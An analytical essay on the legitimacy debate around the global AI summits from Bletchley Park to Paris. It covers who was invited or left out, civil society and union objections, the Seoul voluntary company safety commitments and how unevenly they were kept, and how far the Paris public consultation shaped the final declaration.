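# Who gets a say at the global AI summits: the legitimacy debate from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

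## Bletchley Park, 2023: a small summit on frontier AI and the protest over who was left out

At the global AI summits, governments, technology companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and a fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027. At each summit so far, the host has asked the visiting governments to endorse a declaration, a short text on what they think AI should and should not do.

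The summit series has no treaty, charter or member countries. Each host chooses the subject, guests and programme, and need not follow the previous host. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped to organise the Bletchley summit as the prime minister's representative. A week afterwards, British MPs asked him whether the next two summits would also be about safety, and he replied that this was up to the hosts (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that after four summits there was still no governing framework, central secretariat or coordinating body. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes a secretariat that is still ad hoc. The summit declarations are not binding either. Clifford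 told the MPs that the Bletchley text was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations.

Unlike at the United Nations, where member states have a seat by right, states attend an AI summit at the host's invitation, so arguments about a summit's legitimacy tend to become arguments about who was invited.

### What makes a summit legitimate

Legitimacy, in this debate, is the degree to which the people a body affects accept it as fair, representative and entitled to decide. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on who takes part, from output legitimacy, which depends on what the decisions achieve. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, here called process legitimacy, which depends on how openly and fairly the body works. A summit can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a closed meeting of ten governments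 might produce an excellent safety rule.

In an earlier memo also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) tie legitimacy to the mandate as well. They argue that a summit has more authority to take up a subject if the participating countries have explicitly agreed on it. The British government had announced the objectives for Bletchley two months before the summit.

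Critics of the summits make two separate complaints about who has input. The first is that too few states are involved. Twenty-eight countries took part at Bletchley, out of 193 UN members. The second is about people outside government, such as trade unionists, human rights campaigners and independent researchers. Fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other. A multilateral meeting, which is between governments only, could include every country but no unions. If a meeting were multistakeholder, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part as well, it could still leave out most of Africa even with many British and American unions and charities present.

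### The case for a small meeting

Rishi Sunak's government wanted the summit to focus on frontier AI, which its introductory guidance, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced systems of the day. It was most concerned about misuse, such as someone getting help from a model with a biological or cyber attack, and about loss of control over systems that do not act as people intend. Officials did not deny that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate or displace workers, but they argued that the summit should not duplicate work already under way on those problems in national governments and in forums such as the Council of Europe, the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima process.

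Another argument was that a quick meeting on a narrow subject was worth more than a comprehensive one that came too late. Clifford told the MPs that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that companies would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment behind them. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

The narrow subject also shaped the guest list. The introductory guidance described a "small and focused discussion" among about 100 participants. Bletchley Park is a small venue, as Clifford pointed out in posts reported in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), and the only companies invited would be those building the most powerful models. He defended inviting them on the grounds that their systems might be dangerous and so needed scrutiny. Tech Monitor quoted him as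 wanting a roughly equal mix of cabinet ministers, chief executives, academics and representatives of international civil society. In the end, about 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

Some critics also objected to the word "frontier", which four AI companies had used that July in naming their new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, called it a "moving-target term" that leaves existing models outside regulation. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, defended the summit's focus on frontier models. It argued that the largest models behave in unexpected ways that older systems do not,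 and that holding a meeting about them was no excuse to neglect the rest. Both views can be right, since a separate meeting on frontier models is easy to justify, but whoever defines "frontier" also decides which companies and experts should attend.

### Who was on the list

For weeks, outsiders had to guess who would attend. In late October, Byline Times (2023) carried a complaint that the attendance was opaque and the objectives vague, and UKTN (2023) noted that there was no official list with little over a week to go. The attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance is dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened, and has 120 entries besides the host.

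| Category | Entries | Some of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | University of Oxford, Royal Society, AI Now Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Google, Tencent, Palantir, techUK |
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, UNESCO, OECD, European Commission |

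Civil society appears to outnumber business in these totals because its heading also covers universities and research bodies. Seventeen of the 46 entries are universities or parts of universities, including three from Oxford. Another seven are learned academies or research institutes, such as the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The remaining 22 are a mixed group. One is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the British state set up and Clifford chaired. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is an organ of the African Union. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company also listed under industry. Only a handful are groups that campaign on the harms of AI to ordinary people, such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

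The industry heading is also imprecise, since it covers EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Still, UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40, and 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

Only six of the 46 members of the academic and civil society group come from outside Europe and North America, and just two of those, the African Commission and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, come from Africa or Latin America. No trade union is on the list.

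The list is limited as evidence because it names organisations, not people, and does not show who attended each session, which matters a good deal for the second day.

### The open letter

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and a missed opportunity. They wrote that the guests would speculate about remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. Meanwhile, they said, people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or being denied fair treatment on loans because of their postcode. They asked for the communities most exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table".

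Workers were the most obvious group left out. The American, European and international union confederations, which together represent tens of millions of people, all signed the protest letter. A few days before the letter, Baroness O'Grady, a Labour peer, had asked the government in a written question whether the summit would address hiring and firing by AI, intrusive surveillance and discrimination at work (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Paddy Lillis, the leader of the shopworkers' union, attributed the absence to party politics, saying in Usdaw's *Global Summit on AI Safety* that it was no surprise a Conservative prime minister would not engage with unions. Some businesses felt shut out too. Victor Botev, co-founder of a Norwegian AI start-up, complained to The Next Web (2023) that smaller firms and open-source developers went unheard.

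The guest list supports the letter's claim that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". The accompanying press release spoke of the "exclusion of civil society", which is wrong if taken literally. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* names AI Now and Mozilla among the signatories, and both AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation were on the guest list. But none of the union confederations attended, nor did Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International or Access Now, the human rights organisations that the coordinators named first in their release. The government had mostly chosen groups that specialise in AI and passed over organisations that represent large numbers of people whom AI affects. That is a defensible way to choose participants for a technical discussion of model testing, but a weak basis for speaking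 on the public's behalf.

The charge about the agenda also needs correcting, because present harms did have a place at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes the eight roundtables held on the first day. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society, which included elections, crime and inequality. The other four asked what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a critic of corporate influence, chaired the session on society, and no company executive chaired any of the eight. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared before the MPs with Clifford, said that the press had "massively oversold" the split between present and future risks. Clifford added that researchers had shown the guests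 a model that gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. Still, present harms had only one of the four risk sessions, and none of the eight sessions was about employment.

The organisers' other answer was that people could contribute without attending. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of pre-summit engagement reports 24 events and hundreds of participants, with partners such as the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Participants broadly accepted the frontier risks and raised others, including bias, disinformation and job losses. The consultation was real but late. The government had published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, and the four official events ran from 11 to 25 October, so participants were commenting on a scope that ministers had already fixed. The events were also mainly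 for what the summary calls "domestic voices", and did little for anyone outside Britain. The AI Fringe, a separate programme of talks in London and elsewhere, gave a wider range of people a platform, but it too was outside the summit itself.

Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management, had less patience with the critics. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), he wrote that the alternative to Bletchley "was not a better event" but "nothing at all". This is probably the organisers' best argument, and it is hard to test. Governments were already discussing AI at the G7, the OECD and the UN, as Clifford acknowledged, so some discussion would have continued without the summit. But none of those bodies had made the safety of advanced models their main concern, and a conference that tried to satisfy all hundred signatories might well have taken another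 year to arrange. Still, the argument does not explain why a gathering of 150 people included no trade unionists. Martin himself wanted a broader conversation afterwards that the big technology companies did not capture.

### Objections from inside the room

Some of the guests were also unhappy, and on the first day of the summit civil society participants released a joint statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributed it to 11 organisations, a figure that others have repeated. The published text has 12 signatories: seven organisations and five individuals, including Schaake.

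The seven organisations that signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) asked governments to enforce existing laws, pass new ones where those fell short, and stop relying on voluntary promises. They said companies must not "assign and mark their own homework", so research used to guide policy had to be independent of the industry. They acknowledged that theirs were the views of "a limited few", because the host had invited only a small part of civil society. The communique describes the signatories as based across the UK and USA, and they wanted more people from outside the Global North to be included. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks, which gives some support to Mian's view that the two camps were closer than the newspapers suggested.

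These people had seats but doubted that attending gave them much influence, and the timetable gave them reason to. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, while that day's talks with companies and civil society were still going on. The conclusions of Schaake's roundtable therefore came too late to change the text.

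Fewer people were admitted on the second day, which Clifford told the MPs had a separate invitation list. Sunak chaired a session at which selected governments and nine AI developers agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives there by the institute's count. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told the leaders and executives that she was one of "woefully few" such voices. She welcomed the testing agreement but called it fragile until lawmakers enacted it, and warned that a handful of firms were tightening their hold on the economy. She also hoped that the next summits would include a broader range of people, but the guest list was smaller in Seoul six months later.

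Much of the criticism reflected a suspicion of corporate capture, in which a public process comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. Schaake told Scientific American that a democratic process should be independent of the industry. Felipe Thomaz, a marketing scholar at Oxford, went further and called the summit the result of a year of successful lobbying by the largest AI firms, since approval requirements would keep smaller rivals out. Clifford rejected this, telling the MPs that the summit's approach put the burden on seven very large corporations and left small businesses alone. He said anyone who builds something unusually powerful "should face unusual scrutiny". That is a fair reply to Thomaz, whose argument assumes mandatory approval, which Bletchley did not introduce. It is a weaker reply to Kak, because the scrutiny was voluntary and Clifford conceded that the companies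 could in theory withdraw from it the next day.

### China's invitation

Other critics objected to China's inclusion, and for them the summit would have been more legitimate with fewer countries. In the week before the summit, UKTN called the Chinese government's participation controversial. The critics doubted that a state with which Britain had serious security disputes could be trusted in talks about a technology with military and intelligence uses.

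Clifford answered, PoliticsHome reported, that the conversation had to be "truly global" and so include countries with which Britain had "profound differences". Several of the Oxford academics agreed, including some who disliked much else about the event. John Tasioulas, a philosopher who thought the Declaration largely symbolic, called China's participation perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, since meaningful global regulation is impossible without it. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, credited Britain with avoiding another forum like the G7.

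The organisers admitted China to some sessions and not others. Its ministers joined the first day and a ministerial meeting on the second, a Chinese academic chaired a roundtable, and Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list. China was excluded from Sunak's session on testing. Clifford said that this had always been the plan and did not reflect a disagreement. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and that intrusive security testing required governments with "aligned values" and a history of working together.

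Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, affirmed that bias, privacy and human rights also needed attention, and promised to work together on the science. Chile endorsed the declaration without appearing on the published guest list. New Zealand was on the list but did not join until October 2024. The governments also backed a scientific report on advanced AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for which each of the 28 countries could nominate an expert.

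A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank that attended the summit, called all this "a major diplomatic achievement" and praised Britain for bringing China, Brazil, India and Indonesia into the commitment on testing models before release. According to Clifford, those four countries were never part of that commitment. It covered the G7 members plus Singapore, South Korea and Australia, ten of the 28 governments, with none from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Clifford told the MPs that the place of the Global South had come up "a lot" at the summit, and he counted it among the big unanswered questions.

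## Seoul, 2024: a summit for "inclusive" AI with a shorter guest list

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, a smaller event, on 21 and 22 May 2024, about six months after Bletchley Park. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders, where a select group of AI companies reported on their safety measures. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, while South Korea's foreign ministry held a conference, the AI Global Forum, on the same site. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the forum had mostly the same participants, and the hosts invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session.

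Yoon told the leaders that Seoul would widen the discussion beyond safety to include innovation and inclusivity. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. But these topics also partly met the demands of the 2023 protesters. Ministers discussed AI's effects on employment, as The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* reported. Bletchley had held no session devoted to that subject.

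By "inclusivity", the ministers mostly meant sharing the benefits of AI more widely, rather than sharing decisions about it. In the inclusivity section of their closing statement, they promised digital education, respect for linguistic diversity, and research and training to help developing countries design and use AI. Only one sentence concerned governance, in which they promised to encourage developing countries to join discussions on the UN's development goals and other common interests.

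### Comparing the guest lists

The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) guidance has 50 entries, compared with 120 for Bletchley.

| Category | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
| Governments | 27 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
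| Total | 120 | 50 |

Every category shrank between Bletchley and Seoul. Academia and civil society shrank the most, by four fifths, while industry shrank by just over half. The two groups had been roughly equal at Bletchley, but in Seoul industry had twice as many entries. If all the categories had shrunk at the same rate, 19 academic and civil society bodies would have remained instead of nine.

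The nine were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute, Humane Intelligence, the Canadian research institute Mila and two South Korean universities. AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Mozilla Foundation, all at Bletchley, were missing, and there was still no trade union. A larger share of the group came from outside Europe and North America than at Bletchley (four of nine, compared with six of 46), but all four were Chinese or South Korean. Eight governments on the Bletchley list were also missing, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, which left Rwanda as the only African government and nobody from Latin America.

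Both the Bletchley and Seoul lists count organisations, not people. The Seoul list includes both host governments, but the Bletchley list leaves out the British hosts. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, is under academia in the Bletchley list and industry in the Seoul one. Moving it back to academia would change the Seoul totals only slightly, to ten and 17. Neither list shows who declined to come. CSIS reports that the hosts used the same invitation list as for Bletchley, which probably refers to governments, and that attendance was down.

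### Two texts and two groups of governments

The leaders and the ministers adopted separate texts, both reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The European Union and the same ten countries that had agreed on model testing at Bletchley supported the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration. The leaders wrote that because AI would affect all states, they would "actively include" a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations about governing it. In an annex, they agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models, in an international network.

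The next day's Ministerial Statement had broader support, from 27 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico. The ministers agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for example if it could help someone make a chemical weapon or evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but The Independent reported that it took part in the Seoul talks without signing the statement.

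Eight of the 27 endorsing countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Mexico, are not on the participants list. Some may have joined remotely or added their names without attending. Either way, the number of endorsements is a poor guide to how many governments helped shape the text.

### The South Korean groups' objection

On the eve of the summit, six South Korean organisations issued a joint *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (Minbyun, 2024). They included the digital rights network Jinbonet, the civic watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, and the lawyers' association Minbyun. The groups welcomed the idea of governments meeting to discuss the risks of AI, and wanted them to move from abstract principles to enforceable rules. But they thought all countries and stakeholders should negotiate such rules as equals, not in "an elite club of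 a few developed countries".

They also complained that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or who would take part, and that organisations critical of the South Korean government's AI policies had not been invited. The English version calls the damage to inclusion inadvertent, while the Korean original accuses the organisers of undermining it from the outset.

The guest list supports much of this. The only South Korean entries under academia and civil society are the two universities. The version now online is dated 13 June, three weeks after the summit. On its *AI Seoul Summit programme* page, the UK government had promised only "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society. The groups went too far in writing that the summit excluded civil society, since the Ada Lovelace Institute, for one, was there. It is also hard to prove that the hosts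 left critics out because of their views. But the South Korean government was then preparing an AI law that these groups considered too weak, and it had an obvious interest in a friendly audience.

The groups also objected to the summit's use of the word "inclusion". Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, had said the summit would look for ways to share the benefits of AI and narrow the gaps between countries. The groups replied that developing countries and marginalised people should help govern AI, not only receive or buy it.

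Neither host government appears to have answered them directly. The closest thing to a reply came the same day, when the presidential office said the summit might discuss how to make AI equitable for marginalised countries (Son, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*). This was another promise about benefits, so it did not address the complaint.

### Companies set their own limits

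Companies made the most specific promises in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit of February 2025, a framework for managing severe risks. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model.

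Under the commitments, each company decided what counted as an intolerable risk, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". It also had to explain how, "if at all", civil society, academics and the public were involved in assessing its risks and its framework. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would work out together where risks became severe. Fourteen of the 16 signatories were on the participants list.

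Sunak called the agreement a "world first", and the claim had some merit. No single government had authority over American, Chinese, European and Emirati developers, so a voluntary promise was probably the only kind that could have covered them all in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the agreement as an important step but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

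There were already reasons to doubt that voluntary promises were enough. Computer Weekly cited an April Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's safety institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at Bletchley. Shortly before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that many of the evaluators it interviewed said current testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, a spokesperson said that the agreements "speak for themselves".

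The companies have kept the promise unevenly. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published a tracker after the February 2025 deadline. By its count, six of the 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, repeated those figures. Four more companies had signed by the time of the tracker. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted published frameworks from 12 companies, ten of them among the original 16. The six original signatories without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

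A published framework can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted its peers' strongest practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores are to be expected in such a young field, and they assessed only what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. More damagingly, they found that the language is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has met its commitments. For example, companies say they "may consider" a pause, and several measure their own risks relative to those of competitors.

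By mid-2026 some of the firmest promises had weakened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached the danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out, and it chose reviewers who largely share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. It also told Axios that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Critics of the Seoul commitments, which Mistral had signed, had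 made a similar argument.

The commitments have had more effect where lawmakers have taken them up. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Elected legislatures have given the Seoul commitments some of the authority they lacked in 2024, but companies still write most of the content of the frameworks.

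### The case for a small core

The Oxford-led memo by Velasco and colleagues, written shortly before the Paris summit, makes the fullest argument for keeping the important decisions in a small group. It defines a summit's legitimacy as its "broadly recognized fairness, representativeness, and authority" as a place to make decisions about advanced AI. The memo accepts that a meeting open to every country would score highly by that definition, but argues that it would be hard to manage and might produce only weak agreements. A select group could decide faster and achieve more, though it would appear somewhat less legitimate. In the terms used earlier, the memo would give up some input legitimacy for output legitimacy.

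The memo's solution is to divide the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI and produce most of the political declarations. Countries would qualify on criteria such as their AI capabilities, concentration of experts or jurisdiction over leading developers. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU as likely members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country in Africa or Latin America. The leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if only states could be members. Track 2 would bring together a wider range of countries and voices to discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The memo does not explicitly place civil society in either track, but only Track 2 would be open to broad participation. Track 1 countries would also choose the hosts, and their steering committee could propose which countries to invite to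 Track 2.

Some of the 30 authors had a stake in the subject. Two worked for Google DeepMind, whose parent company would be an obvious candidate for Track 1. Henry de Zoete, one of the four primary authors, had been Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. Others came from universities and research institutes in Europe, North America and China. The memo states that its authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

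Seoul gives some support to the argument for a small core of states. The safety institute network came from the leaders' small group, while Computer Weekly found that the statement adopted by 27 countries lacked specificity. The company commitments are weaker evidence, because the companies could have signed the same text with a hundred governments present.

The proposal would meet part of the South Korean groups' objection. Published membership criteria would be more transparent than a host's private choice, and excluded countries could at least see how to qualify. The memo also argues that poorer countries already have a say on AI in other international bodies, and that the summits are a forum for discussion with no formal power to make decisions. But the Seoul commitments had no legal force either, and they have since helped shape the law in Europe and California.

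The two tracks would make permanent the main problem the groups raised. Poorer countries would discuss the opportunities of AI in Track 2, while richer countries and the companies set the rules for the most powerful systems in Track 1. South Korea would have a seat in Track 1, but its critics at home would not. Keeping the meeting manageable may justify limiting the number of states, but it does not justify including companies without anyone independent to challenge them. A few civil society representatives attended the second day at Bletchley, and their presence did not prevent the agreement on testing.

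## Paris, 2025: wide consultation, and a declaration the US and UK would not sign

France hosted the third summit, with India as co-chair, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley Park. The hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: public services, work, innovation and culture, trust, and international AI governance. Safety, the whole subject of the first summit, came mainly under trust.

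### How France gathered views

Preparations began in the summer of 2024. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the hosts drew on a steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions. More than 800 people from government, business, research and NGOs joined contact groups that met regularly, and others attended about 100 preparatory events around the world. AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association, says the group on work had 40 representatives of governments, companies, universities and the "social partners", the French term for employers' organisations and trade unions. Neither earlier guest list had included a union.

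Five organisations also ran a public consultation: Make.org, which specialises in online consultations; Sciences Po, a Paris university; the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure; the French Digital Council, which advises the government; and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. From mid-September to 4 November 2024 they asked the public one question, which became the title of their report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). Participants could post proposals and vote on other people's. The results page, which has the same title, records 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes, but the report counts only 575 proposals, 502 of them valid.

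People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the French population aged 16 and over. A proposal to ban AI outright won 44% support, with 38% against.

The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. Their more specific requests included mandatory efficiency standards to limit energy use and a report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments. The Future Society said no global AI summit had consulted so widely before. The claim is fair, since the events before Bletchley were much smaller and mainly for a British audience.

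The organisers promised to analyse the consultation's results and submit them to the summit's working groups, but the groups did not have to adopt anything or explain why they had not. *AI Governance* (2025), published just before the summit by the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique, called for open selection of participants, funding for civil society and a duty to respond to contributions. It also reproduced a list by Folly and colleagues of seven "sins" of citizen participation. One is to ask a question too broad for the answers to affect a decision, and the French consultation's question was very broad.

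### From the consultation to the Statement

The four ideas at the top of the results page each had more than 80% of votes in favour. The table compares them with the summit's declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

| Idea and share in favour | What participants proposed | What governments agreed | Result |
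|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor AI and define its role in society (86%) | Human control, to prevent abuse and loss of control | "Human-centric" AI; observatories on jobs and energy | Softened |
| Harmonise ethics and global governance (85%) | A global or European ethics committee; regular scientific reports | A UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on governance | Adopted in part |
| Safeguard democracies (84%) | Action against fake news and foreign interference | Continued work on risks to "information integrity" | Softened |
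| Strengthen legal frameworks (81%) | New regulations, a dedicated agency, citizen oversight | No new law or regulator | Absent |

The second idea came closest to being adopted. Participants had asked for reports on AI like those of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. In the Statement, governments reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel on AI. But UN members had already agreed to create one in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, when the consultation had barely opened, so the commitment is unlikely to have come from the consultation. The governments did not take up the proposed ethics committee.

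The Statement leaves out two other popular ideas, labeling AI-generated content and securing personal data, and does not mention privacy. Governments backed observatories that would measure AI's effects on jobs and the environment but not limit them.

The drafters do not deserve the blame for all of this. Many participants wanted European regulation, and the EU had already passed its AI Act. A declaration that dozens of countries have to accept is also a poor way to create a regulator. And some of the summit's results lay outside the Statement. For example, the experts had suggested a "GreenAI Leaderboard", and the summit launched an AI Energy Score Leaderboard. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the initiatives that partly filled the gaps. Because no one was required to respond to the consultation, outsiders cannot tell whether the leaderboard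 came from it.

The Statement was largely settled before the summit opened. EU governments began a written vote on 5 February and had all approved the text by the evening of 6 February, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records. Italy voted in favour but noted that it did not have enough details about the main initiative, a platform for public interest AI, to decide whether to join. The text circulated the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), already described in the past tense what participants from "XX countries" had discussed in Paris. The final version is nearly identical. The main change was to a sentence on governance, in which governments no longer wrote that they had worked towards a mapping of existing efforts, only that they took note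 of those efforts. At Bletchley, too, the host had announced the declaration before the talks with civil society were over.

### How much influence participants had

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of open copyright licences, was an official participant and spoke on a panel about governance. In *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact*, it welcomed the diversity of civil society voices on panels and in workshops, and said many other groups had told it the tone was markedly different from that of the summits in Britain and South Korea. It acknowledged that civil society did not "hold the pen" on declarations or join world leaders in the negotiating room, but argued that if civil society stayed away, nobody would speak for the public interest.

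Konstantinos Komaitis of DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council in Washington, was harsher. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), he wrote that the summit "was not really multistakeholder" and that civil society organisations had found it extremely difficult to get a ticket. He also wrote that governments met behind closed doors on the second day and that the communique drew only on government input. The EU documents are consistent with his account of the drafting. His claim that governments did not interact directly with anyone else on the first day is less consistent with the official programme, which billed that day as a forum for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, though attending the same forum does not mean they talked much.

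Several attendees preferred the side events to the main summit. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for an open internet, told Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* that the French had done a good job of "broadening the tent". But she found that people spoke more freely at the side events, where they could say how angry they were about the market power of a few companies. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped this level of civil society participation would be "the floor and not the ceiling".

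Two coalitions addressed AI's environmental impact. France helped launch the official one, for sustainable AI, whose supporters included 37 technology companies. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates automated systems, joined what it called a very different "coalition" of more than 100 civil society organisations. Its *AI Action Summit in Paris* argued that the summit should have challenged the large technology companies' "bigger-is-better" mentality. The official coalition could promote more efficient models and data centres, but it was unlikely to ask whether the industry should build fewer of them.

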